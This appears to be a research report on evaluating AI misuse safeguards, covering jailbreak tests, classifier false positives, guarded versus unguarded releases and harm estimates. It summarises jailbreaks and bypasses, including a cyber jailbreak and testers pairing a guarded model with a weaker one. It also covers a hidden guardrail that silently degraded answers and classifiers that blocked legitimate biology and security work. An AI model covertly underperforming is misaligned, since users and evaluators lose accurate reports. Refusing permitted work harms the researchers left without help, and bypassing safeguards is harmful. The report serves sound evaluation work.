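These tests count different events as failures. Gray Swan counts any attempt that gets through. FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on most of a domain's requests. Like FAR.AI, the Institute looks for a universal jailbreak, but it also expects the answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

This can reverse the ranking of two models. In a hypothetical example, 5% of attempts against Model A succeed, but no attack works on it reliably. Only 1% of attempts against Model B succeed, but all of those use one attack that works on every request. B is five times safer by success rate, but A is safer by number of universal jailbreaks because it has none. A person who wants one answer might prefer to attack A, while a person who needs help throughout a long project would prefer B.

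Some published results seem to conflict. On 27 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco had obtained biological weapons information from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with success rates as high as 88%. Two days later, FAR.AI announced that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood all its attacks. Both findings could be correct, since a model can reveal some information about biological weapons and still have no universal jailbreak. Cisco may also have used easier requests or different versions of the models.

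The tests also differ on which subject companies defend best. FAR.AI and the Institute found guardrails harder to break in biology than in other domains, while Gray Swan found that the guardrails of all three new models were slightly weaker in biology than in chemistry. The choice of requests could explain the difference. Experts who reviewed FAR.AI's requests were less sure that those on chemistry and explosives were for misuse, and a model may be more willing to answer a question that has plausible innocent uses.

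Results also disagree because testers face different layers of protection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a jailbreak test of the model without the full set of safeguards that protect the public version. The public version would be harder to break, so a score from that test shouldn't be compared with one from FAR.AI.

In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio reports that models' scores on its refusal test change from one day to the next, which it takes as evidence that companies are modifying their safeguards. A ranking from July may therefore be wrong by August, even if no company has released a new model.

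Researchers have no agreed way to settle these differences. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds that the field lacks a shared method for judging whether safeguards work or for comparing them across models. Until it has one, the safest use of a ranking is to compare models within a single test.

### When nothing breaks

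The $14,000 figure is a statistical estimate of the least an attacker would have to spend to break Claude Fable 5 using FAR.AI's method, if a universal jailbreak exists at all. It is not the amount FAR.AI spent trying.

If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of all such attacks would. But FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so about 300,000 combinations could still work. The result is good evidence that an attacker choosing combinations at random would need many attempts, but much weaker evidence that no working combination exists.

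It is also weak evidence about attackers who use other methods. FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance and excluded those that adapt to a model's responses. Even the expert in its test had to spread the 500 attacks evenly across different approaches, and did not tailor them to any model. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated adaptive attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

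Tests of GPT-5.5 show how much the search method matters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the model, but the Institute's experts had needed only six hours to find one for cyber misuse. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, that is $1,200 of labour, less than a tenth of the minimum FAR.AI estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's updates may have fixed the weakness before FAR.AI ran its test, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. But FAR.AI's price estimates assume random search, so they are a poor guide to what a skilled team would have to pay.

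Claude Fable 5 has a similar history. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted the model in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June once a fix was in place. FAR.AI's clean result came about two weeks later. The fix may have worked well, but someone had recently bypassed the model's guardrails.

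A developer can search for jailbreaks much more extensively than an outside group can. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching it for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed price of one dollar an hour, that would cost about 50 times FAR.AI's $14,000 estimate. A search of that size is reassuring only if OpenAI fixed what it found and the search covered the kinds of attack people use. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again, and will keep running automated attacks after release.

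When testers fail to break a model's guardrails, the result is most informative if the same testers broke another model's guardrails with the same budget. FAR.AI's result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger evidence because its attacks worked so often on the other two models. If all four models had withstood the attacks, the attacks might simply have been poor.

### What a broken guardrail leaves unknown

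A successful jailbreak shows that help was available from the model, but not that the help was correct or that the recipient could have used it. Timm and colleagues did not assess the accuracy of the replies or the uplift they would give, and the people who checked the automated grading were experts in attacking models, not in weapons. The Institute warns of a similar limit to its own timings, because a model's compliance does not show whether a novice could understand or use the answer.

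Someone who can break a guardrail may still be unable to carry out the task it blocks. Seven hours of work by a professional jailbreaker is weak evidence of what a novice with a biology textbook could do. But if one person finds a jailbreak and shares it, others can use it until the company notices and fixes it, so the time needed to find a jailbreak can greatly overstate the effort later users need. Switching to a less protected model may take even less effort.

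Guardrails that withstand attacks do not guarantee low uplift. FAR.AI used requests that the models almost always classed as harmful, so its results do not cover the "onboarding" uplift a novice can get from innocent-looking questions.

Researchers disagree about how useful a jailbroken model is. In some earlier studies, jailbreaks made a model's answers worse, so an attacker who succeeds may still lose some of the uplift. In Anthropic's small 2025 planning trial, volunteers with a jailbroken model did significantly worse than those with an unguarded model. But the Institute's universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar unguarded model. Timm and colleagues also cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable. If that holds for people as well as for test scores, a guardrail on a 2026 model gives little protection once someone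 has a reliable jailbreak. Repeating Anthropic's trial with a current model and many more volunteers would test this directly.

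## What changes when the same model is released with and without guardrails?

In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 is available to anyone and has extra guardrails on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those guardrails lifted and is available only to vetted users. This is the closest public comparison of a leading model with its guardrails on and off, although almost all the published results come from the model working without human users.

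### From flag to fallback

Anthropic had long run a classifier that blocked a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. Fable 5 has new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry more broadly, and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Another guardrail covers work on building frontier AI models.

Anthropic explains that cyber requests go through two checks. A probe, a detector that measures the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained to recognise harmful exchanges, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the exchange.

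On the website and in the apps, Claude Opus 4.8 then answers instead of Fable 5, and users see a notice of the switch. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model at the time. Software developers who use the programming interface (API) get a block and a stated reason by default, but they can turn on the fallback.

Anyone who tests the guarded model therefore has to decide how to score a flagged task. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic scored flagged tasks as zero on one computer-use test of Fable 5.1, the September update, and let an Opus model finish them on the others. Letting Opus finish produces a higher score and reflects what most people on the website get, while a zero reflects what a blocked developer gets.

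### Capability withheld on cyber tasks

Anthropic ran its June cyber tests on Mythos 5 with the guardrails off. It published no separate scores for Fable 5, the guarded model, saying that the classifiers trigger so consistently that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8. The table therefore uses Opus 4.8's scores in place of Fable 5's.

| Test | Mythos 5, guardrails off | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
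|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a working attack on known flaws in the Firefox browser | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 points |
| Steps completed towards an attack on known flaws in the Chrome browser | 78% | 40% | 38 points |
| Finding a flaw in open-source software without clues and beginning to exploit it | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 points |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 points |

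Falling back from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 can withhold only the difference in capability between the two models, which varies greatly by task. Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing a flaw that someone has described to it, so sending that request to Opus 4.8 hardly hinders an attacker. Opus 4.8 rarely turns a Firefox flaw into a working attack, so the fallback withholds most of what Mythos 5 can do on that task.

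Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs of the Chrome test, which supports using Opus 4.8 as the stand-in. But the flag came after 27 turns on average, out of a maximum of 300, so the stronger model had already done some work. Fable 5 made no progress on the cyber tests in a mode that blocked flagged tasks outright, so those early turns were probably of little use by themselves. Opus 4.8 might still do better when it takes over work that a stronger model has started. A direct score for Fable 5 would show whether it does.

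Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 provides no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8. That is a sensible baseline for deciding whether to release Fable 5, because Opus 4.8 was already public. But the comparison doesn't show how much guarded AI helps attackers, since Opus 4.8 may itself provide a lot of uplift over a search engine. However, the public version of Opus 4.8 has cyber guardrails, and Anthropic turned all safeguards off for the Chrome test, so a real user might get less help than the table shows.

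These scores measure how much capability the guardrails withhold from the model's output, not how much they reduce human uplift. A novice given Mythos 5 might not know which flaw to attack or what to do after breaking in, and would then lose much less than 79.6 points by switching to Fable 5. A skilled attacker might make up part of the difference with their own work. Anthropic's human uplift trials of Mythos 5 don't show how much uplift the guardrails remove, because they used a version without guardrails. A trial could measure this by comparing volunteers who used Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 or no AI. The Opus 4.8 group would show whether Fable 5 gives people any more help than the fallback model does.

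### How the gap moved in later releases

The choice of fallback model matters more as Anthropic's ordinary models improve. In Anthropic's September tests, Mythos 5.1 wrote working Firefox attacks in 98.0% of attempts and Claude Opus 5, a newer public model, did so in 52.4%. Fable 5.1 still sends flagged cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8, while biology requests go to Opus 5. If the cyber requests also went to Opus 5, the model answering them would be about six times as likely as Opus 4.8 to produce a working attack, before accounting for Opus 5's own guardrails.

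Anthropic has published scores for both versions on a few general tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. For version 5.2, released in November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific computing. The gap comes from tasks where the guardrails intervened. A developer would hope to see gaps this small on mostly legitimate work.

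For dangerous subjects, Anthropic still publishes only the Mythos scores, which it compares with scores from Opus 5.5, its best ordinary model, tested without safeguards. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on one set of cyberattack scenarios and Opus 5.5 scored 67.6%. On a protein design test, they scored 85.1% and 82.6%. Falling back to a model that close would withhold little capability, so most of the protection would have to come from that model's own guardrails.

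### Attempts to get past the classifiers

All of these scores are for a user who makes no effort to avoid the classifiers. To simulate a determined user, Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get a model to do short offensive tasks in up to 400 turns and could go back and try again when blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

The new classifiers made Fable 5 harder to misuse. But an attacker with one of these simple tasks could have used Opus 4.8 instead, which was still on sale and complied more than half the time. We can therefore learn little from the drop from 57% to 5% about how many such tasks an attacker could complete overall. The drop matters more for harder tasks, which only Fable 5 can do.

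Outside testers made some progress in bypassing the guardrails. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak in a few hours that worked for single answers about cyberattacks. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5 to produce several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get a complete attack. Its tests were still running when Anthropic released the model. A public contest tested similar guardrails on Opus 4.8. About 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took 1,000 hours, produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one, but contestants could not automate their attacks or return to an earlier point after a block. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting a jailbreak that led to one working Firefox attack.

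The jailbreak that led to the US government's June restrictions came from Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws when given the same work, and that every model tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the jailbreak did bypass the guardrails, but it gave attackers no capability they couldn't already get from other models.

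Anthropic has since proposed grading jailbreaks by how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. This would make measuring jailbreaks more like measuring uplift. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion, but it led to both models being offline for more than two weeks.

A score for one guarded model doesn't measure what a person could do by combining it with another model. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working attack from it alone. In four sessions the testers got one, each time because a second, less capable model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own, but reports no test of this.

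### A guardrail that users could not see

Fable 5's guardrail on frontier AI development originally worked differently from its other guardrails. When Fable 5 detected work such as building the systems that train large models, it still answered, but with what Anthropic called "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness", and users saw no notice. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

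Critics objected that a tool should either do what a person asks or tell them that it won't. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, criticised Anthropic for modifying the model without telling the user. Anthropic said, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that it kept the safeguard hidden because people can probe a visible one, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, and that takes time to get right.

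Within two days of the launch, Anthropic announced that flagged requests on AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those on cybersecurity and biology. Interconnects welcomed the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. According to AI Directory, Anthropic warned that the visible version might catch more harmless requests because it needs broader detection rules.

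For researchers, the main problem with a hidden guardrail is that it makes a model look less capable than it is. If a model can complete 60% of a set of AI research tasks but a hidden guardrail cuts this to 40%, an outside tester would record 40% and might report that the model is far from automating AI research. Without knowing the 60% figure, the tester also could not calculate the guardrail's effect. A guardrail that affects only 0.03% of traffic could still distort the test, because nearly all of that traffic could be the kind of work the test contains.

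Human trials would have the same difficulty. Researchers who searched the chat logs for refusals would find none and might conclude that the guardrail had not acted. Volunteers might blame themselves for the poor answers. Legitimate users could not report false positives they never noticed, as with deliberately misleading answers.

Hidden guardrails have one advantage in a trial, which is that they would help researchers separate the loss of capability from discouragement, though both count in real use. Volunteers who see a notice that they have the guarded model may give up or go elsewhere, whereas those who see no notice are more likely to carry on as they would with an unguarded model. Researchers could do this honestly by telling everyone beforehand that some people will get a limited model, and by having the developer privately log each intervention.

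### Why most flags can be wrong

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. To fix the Amazon bypass, Anthropic added a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

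Even an accurate classifier is wrong most of the time when harmful requests are rare. In the following hypothetical, 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, the classifier detects 95% of harmful requests, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. Out of 10 million requests, the results would be:

| | Harmful | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 |
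| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |

The share of flags that are correct is

harmful requests flagged / all requests flagged = 95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.94%

or about 1 in 106. For each harmful request it catches, the classifier blocks or downgrades about 105 legitimate ones.

Catching more harmful requests would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the classifier caught every one, only about 1 flag in 101 would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate by 85%, to 0.015%, would raise the share to about 1 in 17. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 105,000 legitimate requests. The frequency of harmful requests matters just as much. If 1 in 1,000 requests about hacking were harmful, about half of the original classifier's flags on that subject would be correct.

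Whether 1 in 106 is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Most people would lose little by getting an answer from a slightly weaker model. Banning every flagged user, or reporting them to the police, would be indefensible. Looking for accounts with repeated flags would clear most ordinary users, but not virologists, whose work would trigger the classifier repeatedly.

Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. This is consistent with a low error rate per request. At the hypothetical rate of 0.1%, a session of 50 legitimate requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one false positive if errors were independent. In practice, errors would cluster by subject, so a novelist might never see a fallback while a biologist saw one in every session.

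Anthropic also tests how often its models refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of these requests on the API without extra instructions. The test doesn't count an answer from Opus 4.8 as a refusal, so the rate could be this low even if many answers were downgraded.

### Biologists and security defenders

At launch, Fable 5 sent almost every biology question to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had decided that blocking only obvious weapons questions was no longer enough, because its newest models could help well-resourced attackers with real research.

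In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 itself could now answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

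Security defenders regained more access in September with Fable 5.1, which lets everyone look for flaws in source code. This is close to what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. Fable 5.1 still blocks searching for flaws in compiled programs, whose source code is not visible, because attackers do this more often than defenders. It also blocks exploit writing and penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.1 blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5.

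Anthropic describes the September improvement both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of its programming tool. These are different measures. Some of the interventions disappeared because Anthropic changed what it allows, which did not require a more accurate classifier. Neither this figure nor the 85% for biology measures the share of legitimate requests that the guardrails still catch.

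Anthropic also counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier wasn't meant to block that request. A vaccine researcher's virology question doesn't count, because Anthropic means to block that subject for everyone without special access, but the question is legitimate and the researcher still gets the weaker model. If all blocked legitimate requests were counted, the remaining false positives would mostly affect the people who would gain most from the stronger model.

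*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defends the launch on the reasonable grounds that Anthropic would not have given the public Mythos 5 without these guardrails. The alternative to falling back to Opus in 5% of sessions was therefore using Opus in all of them. For most people, Fable 5 was an improvement even with its false positives. But a virologist gained almost nothing at work, and a software developer whose program stopped at an unexpected block could have been worse off than with Opus throughout.

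### Vetted access as a remedy

Vetted access gives some of these people the stronger model without loosening the guardrails for everyone. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for companies that defend important software. It later added the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. Each programme relaxes guardrails only where the work requires it, so an approved biologist does not also get help with cyberattacks.

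A classifier evaluates the request, while vetting adds information about the person. If vetting works well, harmful requests become rarer among approved users, so Anthropic can remove a classifier that would mostly have interrupted legitimate work. But a mistaken approval is worse than a missed flag, because it gives the wrong person the unguarded capability for every request rather than just one.

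Access has widened slowly. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and the biology programme had just enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. A vaccine laboratory in Denmark would have had to keep using the fallback model, however good its reasons for wanting access. By November, Anthropic was inviting organisations with beneficial uses in either field to apply through expanded programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Students and independent researchers may still find it harder to qualify than established companies, and applying takes too long for a technician who is already responding to an attack.

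Anthropic has also built Claude Security, which gives business customers some of the benefit of Mythos without direct access to it. The product uses Mythos to scan a customer's code for flaws and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. This may be enough for a defender who only needs to fix software, but someone who wants to write an exploit would still have to apply for direct access.

Vetting happens when people apply, but an approved employee could later misuse the model or lose control of an account. By default, Anthropic keeps traffic on Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse, including attacks spread over many requests.

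## How can test results be turned into an estimate of harm prevented?

A jailbreak test measures how much effort it takes to get past a guardrail. To estimate how much harm the guardrail prevents, a developer also needs to know how many people try to misuse the model, how long they keep trying, and what they could do without the model.

In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a five-step procedure for judging safeguards. It asks a developer to start by stating what its safeguards have to prevent and which attackers they have to stop. The developer then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, preferably with help from outside testers, and plans regular retests because people keep finding new jailbreaks. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan justify its original claim.

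This procedure would expose a company that had never decided which attackers it was worried about. But if testers need 40 hours to find a jailbreak, the developer still has to judge whether that would deter the people it wants to stop. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this problem by introducing a way to connect test results to an estimate of risk.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

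*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one covers misuse by novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and counts only attempts on which a novice spends more than two weeks.

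In their model, the expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from each success. The integral is the average chance of success. It combines p(t), the chance of succeeding after spending time t, with f(t), which describes how long people are willing to keep going. The developer calculates R for a world with the guarded model and for a world without the model, and the difference is the residual uplift expressed as harm. (The printed formula for the world without the model uses the unguarded model's success curve, apparently by mistake.)

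The guardrail enters the model as lost time. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can use two a day, so the work takes 50 days with an unguarded model. If getting each answer past the guardrail takes an extra day and a half, the same progress takes 200 days. In symbols,

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

where r is the number of answers, Q is the number a novice can use per day, and E(r) is the extra time spent on the guardrail. The guardrail prevents harm because many people who would spend 50 days on a project won't spend 200.

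If a novice could copy a jailbreak that kept working, the guardrail would add almost no delay to a project of two weeks or more, even if an expert had needed hours to find the jailbreak. Most of the delay would then have to come from banning users and fixing the jailbreak.

Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of bans separately. In the main test, the developer leaves the red team's accounts open but adds time to a tester's score whenever it would have banned that tester. Another team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use.

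The imaginary developer also retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole list of requests before the next fix, while a real novice could use only a few answers a day. So during the test, the developer applies fixes after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

If the safeguards fail, the developer has a month to repair them or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that appears after release and is never fixed. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who acted within a month would be in time.

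That result depends on novices needing months to finish, but cyberattacks can be much faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes intruders who went from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

### Which inputs are guesses

| Input | Where the figure comes from |
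|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert guess |
| Damage per success | Expert guess |
| Time people will spend | Expert guess |
| Chance of success without the model | Expert guess |
| Chance of success with the unguarded model | Expert estimate, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| Answers a novice can use per day | Expert estimate, using the same tests |
| Time needed to get past the guardrail | Red-team measurement, extrapolated |
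| Time lost to a ban | Separate red-team measurement, with expert adjustments |

Only the last two rows come from direct tests of the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is more helpful than having no model. That seems right if developers publish their inputs, because critics can then change a guess and see how much the estimate changes.

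A developer can estimate the share of uplift a guardrail removes without knowing the number of attempts or the damage per success, because both multiply every term and cancel out. A developer who doesn't know whether to expect 10 attempts a year or 1,000 can still estimate that share, but not how many attacks the guardrail prevents. This works only if the model doesn't change how many people try. If a chatbot's encouragement persuades more people to start, the calculation misses some of the harm.

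Human uplift trials could replace some of the guesses about success rates, which experts have estimated poorly. Before Active Site's laboratory trial, experts and forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would finish the core tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, were more accurate than the biosecurity and virology experts. The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. If they are right, assuming that harm rises by the same ratio as success on a proxy task would overstate the danger.

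The same organisation has asked experts about prevented harm directly. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell to 0.4% if safeguards were also in place.

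By subtraction, the safeguards would remove about 89% of the added risk. But the experts judged a package that included protection against jailbreaks, a requirement to keep leading models closed, and screening of synthetic DNA orders, so their answers don't show how much guardrails alone would achieve. The requirement for closed models could matter a great deal because it removes one of the main alternatives for a blocked user.

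### Where blocked users go

Real users blocked by a guardrail would go back to a search engine or try another AI model, but Clymer and colleagues' model has no term for this displacement. Read literally, its equation implies that every novice keeps struggling with the guardrail, so a perfect guardrail would leave novices less likely to succeed than people who never had the AI model.

Suppose 100 people each make one attempt, and 1% would succeed with ordinary tools and 3% with an unguarded model. The guardrail stops 80 of them, and the other 20 get the model's full help.

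| Situation | Calculation | Expected successes | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools only | 100 × 1% | 1.0 | not applicable |
| Unguarded model | 100 × 3% | 3.0 | 0% |
| Guarded model, all 80 return to ordinary tools | 20 × 3% + 80 × 1% | 1.4 | 80% |
| Guarded model, 24 of the 80 switch to an open-weight model that gives 2% | 20 × 3% + 56 × 1% + 24 × 2% | 1.64 | 68% |

The unguarded model adds 2.0 expected successes. The guardrail prevents 1.6 of them if nobody switches to another model, and 1.36 if 24 people do. In general,

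share removed = b × [1 − s × (o − n) / (u − n)]

where b is the share of people the guardrail stops and s is the share of those people who switch. The success rates are n with ordinary tools, o with the open-weight model and u with the unguarded closed model.

If all 80 people switched, the guardrail would remove only 40% of the uplift. If the open-weight model were also as good as the closed one, the guardrail would remove none, although it would still stop 80% of the people who tried to misuse the closed model.

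The developer could defend a higher figure than 68%. Suppose that 30 of the 100 people would have used the open-weight model if the developer had never released its own. Expected successes without the developer's model would then have been 1.3 instead of 1.0. The unguarded model adds 1.7 to that baseline, and the guardrail prevents 1.36 of those, which is 80% again. The guardrail removes 80% of the uplift from the developer's model, but 68% of the uplift from AI as a whole. The uplift from its own model is relevant to the developer's decision about releasing it, but a government preparing for attacks needs to know the total uplift from AI.

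The example also assumes that the people who get past the guardrail are no more capable than the rest. Suppose instead that those 20 would succeed 7% of the time with the model and the other 80 would succeed 2% of the time, which keeps the average at 3%. Then, even if everyone who is stopped returns to ordinary tools and succeeds 1% of the time, the expected number of successes with the guardrail is 2.2, and the guardrail removes only 40% of the uplift. Such a difference in capability seems likely, since patience and technical skill help with both jailbreaks and many of the tasks that guardrails are meant to block.

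### How far behind the alternatives are

A determined user can look for the most capable model with weak safeguards, so the value of one company's guardrail depends partly on what other developers release. Users may not have to remove an open-weight model's safeguards themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

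The largest models are harder to run, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the expertise this requires concentrates their risk among well-resourced attackers. Bengio and colleagues also expect many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. A novice might therefore end up with a smaller model that is much less capable than the best open-weight ones.

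Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier, but on long simulated attacks it matched only a model almost seven months older. Safeguards barely interfered with AISI's tests.

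Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities as of October. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months on its general capabilities index in the first part of 2026.

A model's lag also depends on the test. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on a broad set of benchmarks. On AISI's short cyber tasks, the same model matched a model released five months earlier. When the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Opus 4.8 in a public ranking of text answers, and suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But The Decoder reports that Chinese open-weight models still clearly trail on cyber. An estimate of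 prevented harm should use the lag on the dangerous task itself, and these cyber and general results are a poor guide to the lag in biology.

Because open-weight models keep improving, some of the protection from a guardrail on a closed model is temporary. If the open-weight model in the example improved until it also gave a 3% chance of success, the share of uplift removed would fall from 68% to 56%, with the same 24 people switching. Open-weight models may already be catching up on browser attacks, one of the abilities that Claude Fable 5's guardrails block. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, at about $1,000 each.

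Defenders benefit from the delay only if they act quickly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this as a race. In one example, defenders take an average of two years to deploy a protection, and adversaries take an average of three months to switch to a substitute model. The defenders have about an 11% chance of deploying the protection within a year and before the adversaries switch. These speeds are illustrative. The paper argues that researchers need to measure substitution directly, because a lag on a benchmark doesn't show how quickly adversaries change models. It also finds that safeguards experts can remove may still be worthwhile, since they can deter opportunistic users.

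### What companies' misuse reports show

Companies can see some misuse directly. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months.

That increase doesn't show that misuse became eight times as common, or that Anthropic became eight times as good at stopping it. The company also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries, and it gives no breakdown by type of harm. A single organisation can also hold thousands of accounts. Anthropic linked nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accuses of using them to copy Claude's abilities.

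Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report is more informative because it describes what people did when guardrails hindered them. It includes five cases of biological research with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm, and it chose the cases in the report because they were notable rather than typical.

One case is direct evidence of displacement. Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible, and Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the time lost to the ban was very short, although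 this operator had far more resources than the novices in their model.

In another case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimates that the help was mostly clerical. A developer that can't stop someone entirely would hope to limit them in this way. But Anthropic had no comparison, so its estimate of how much uplift the classifiers prevented is a judgement.

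The classifiers did much less in the other three cases. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project focused on weakening a virus. Two projects on toxins also went ahead largely unimpeded, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, but these researchers were designing new molecules.

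To calculate a rate of prevention from any of this, Anthropic would also need to know how many people tried to misuse its models and how many of them would have caused harm without its guardrails. Suppose a company reports catching 50 misusers in one half-year and 100 in the next. Those counts wouldn't show whether more or fewer misusers escaped notice. If there were 200 misusers in both periods, detection improved from 25% to 50% and the number who escaped fell from 150 to 100. If detection stayed at 25%, the number of misusers doubled from 200 to 400 and the number who escaped rose from 150 to 300.

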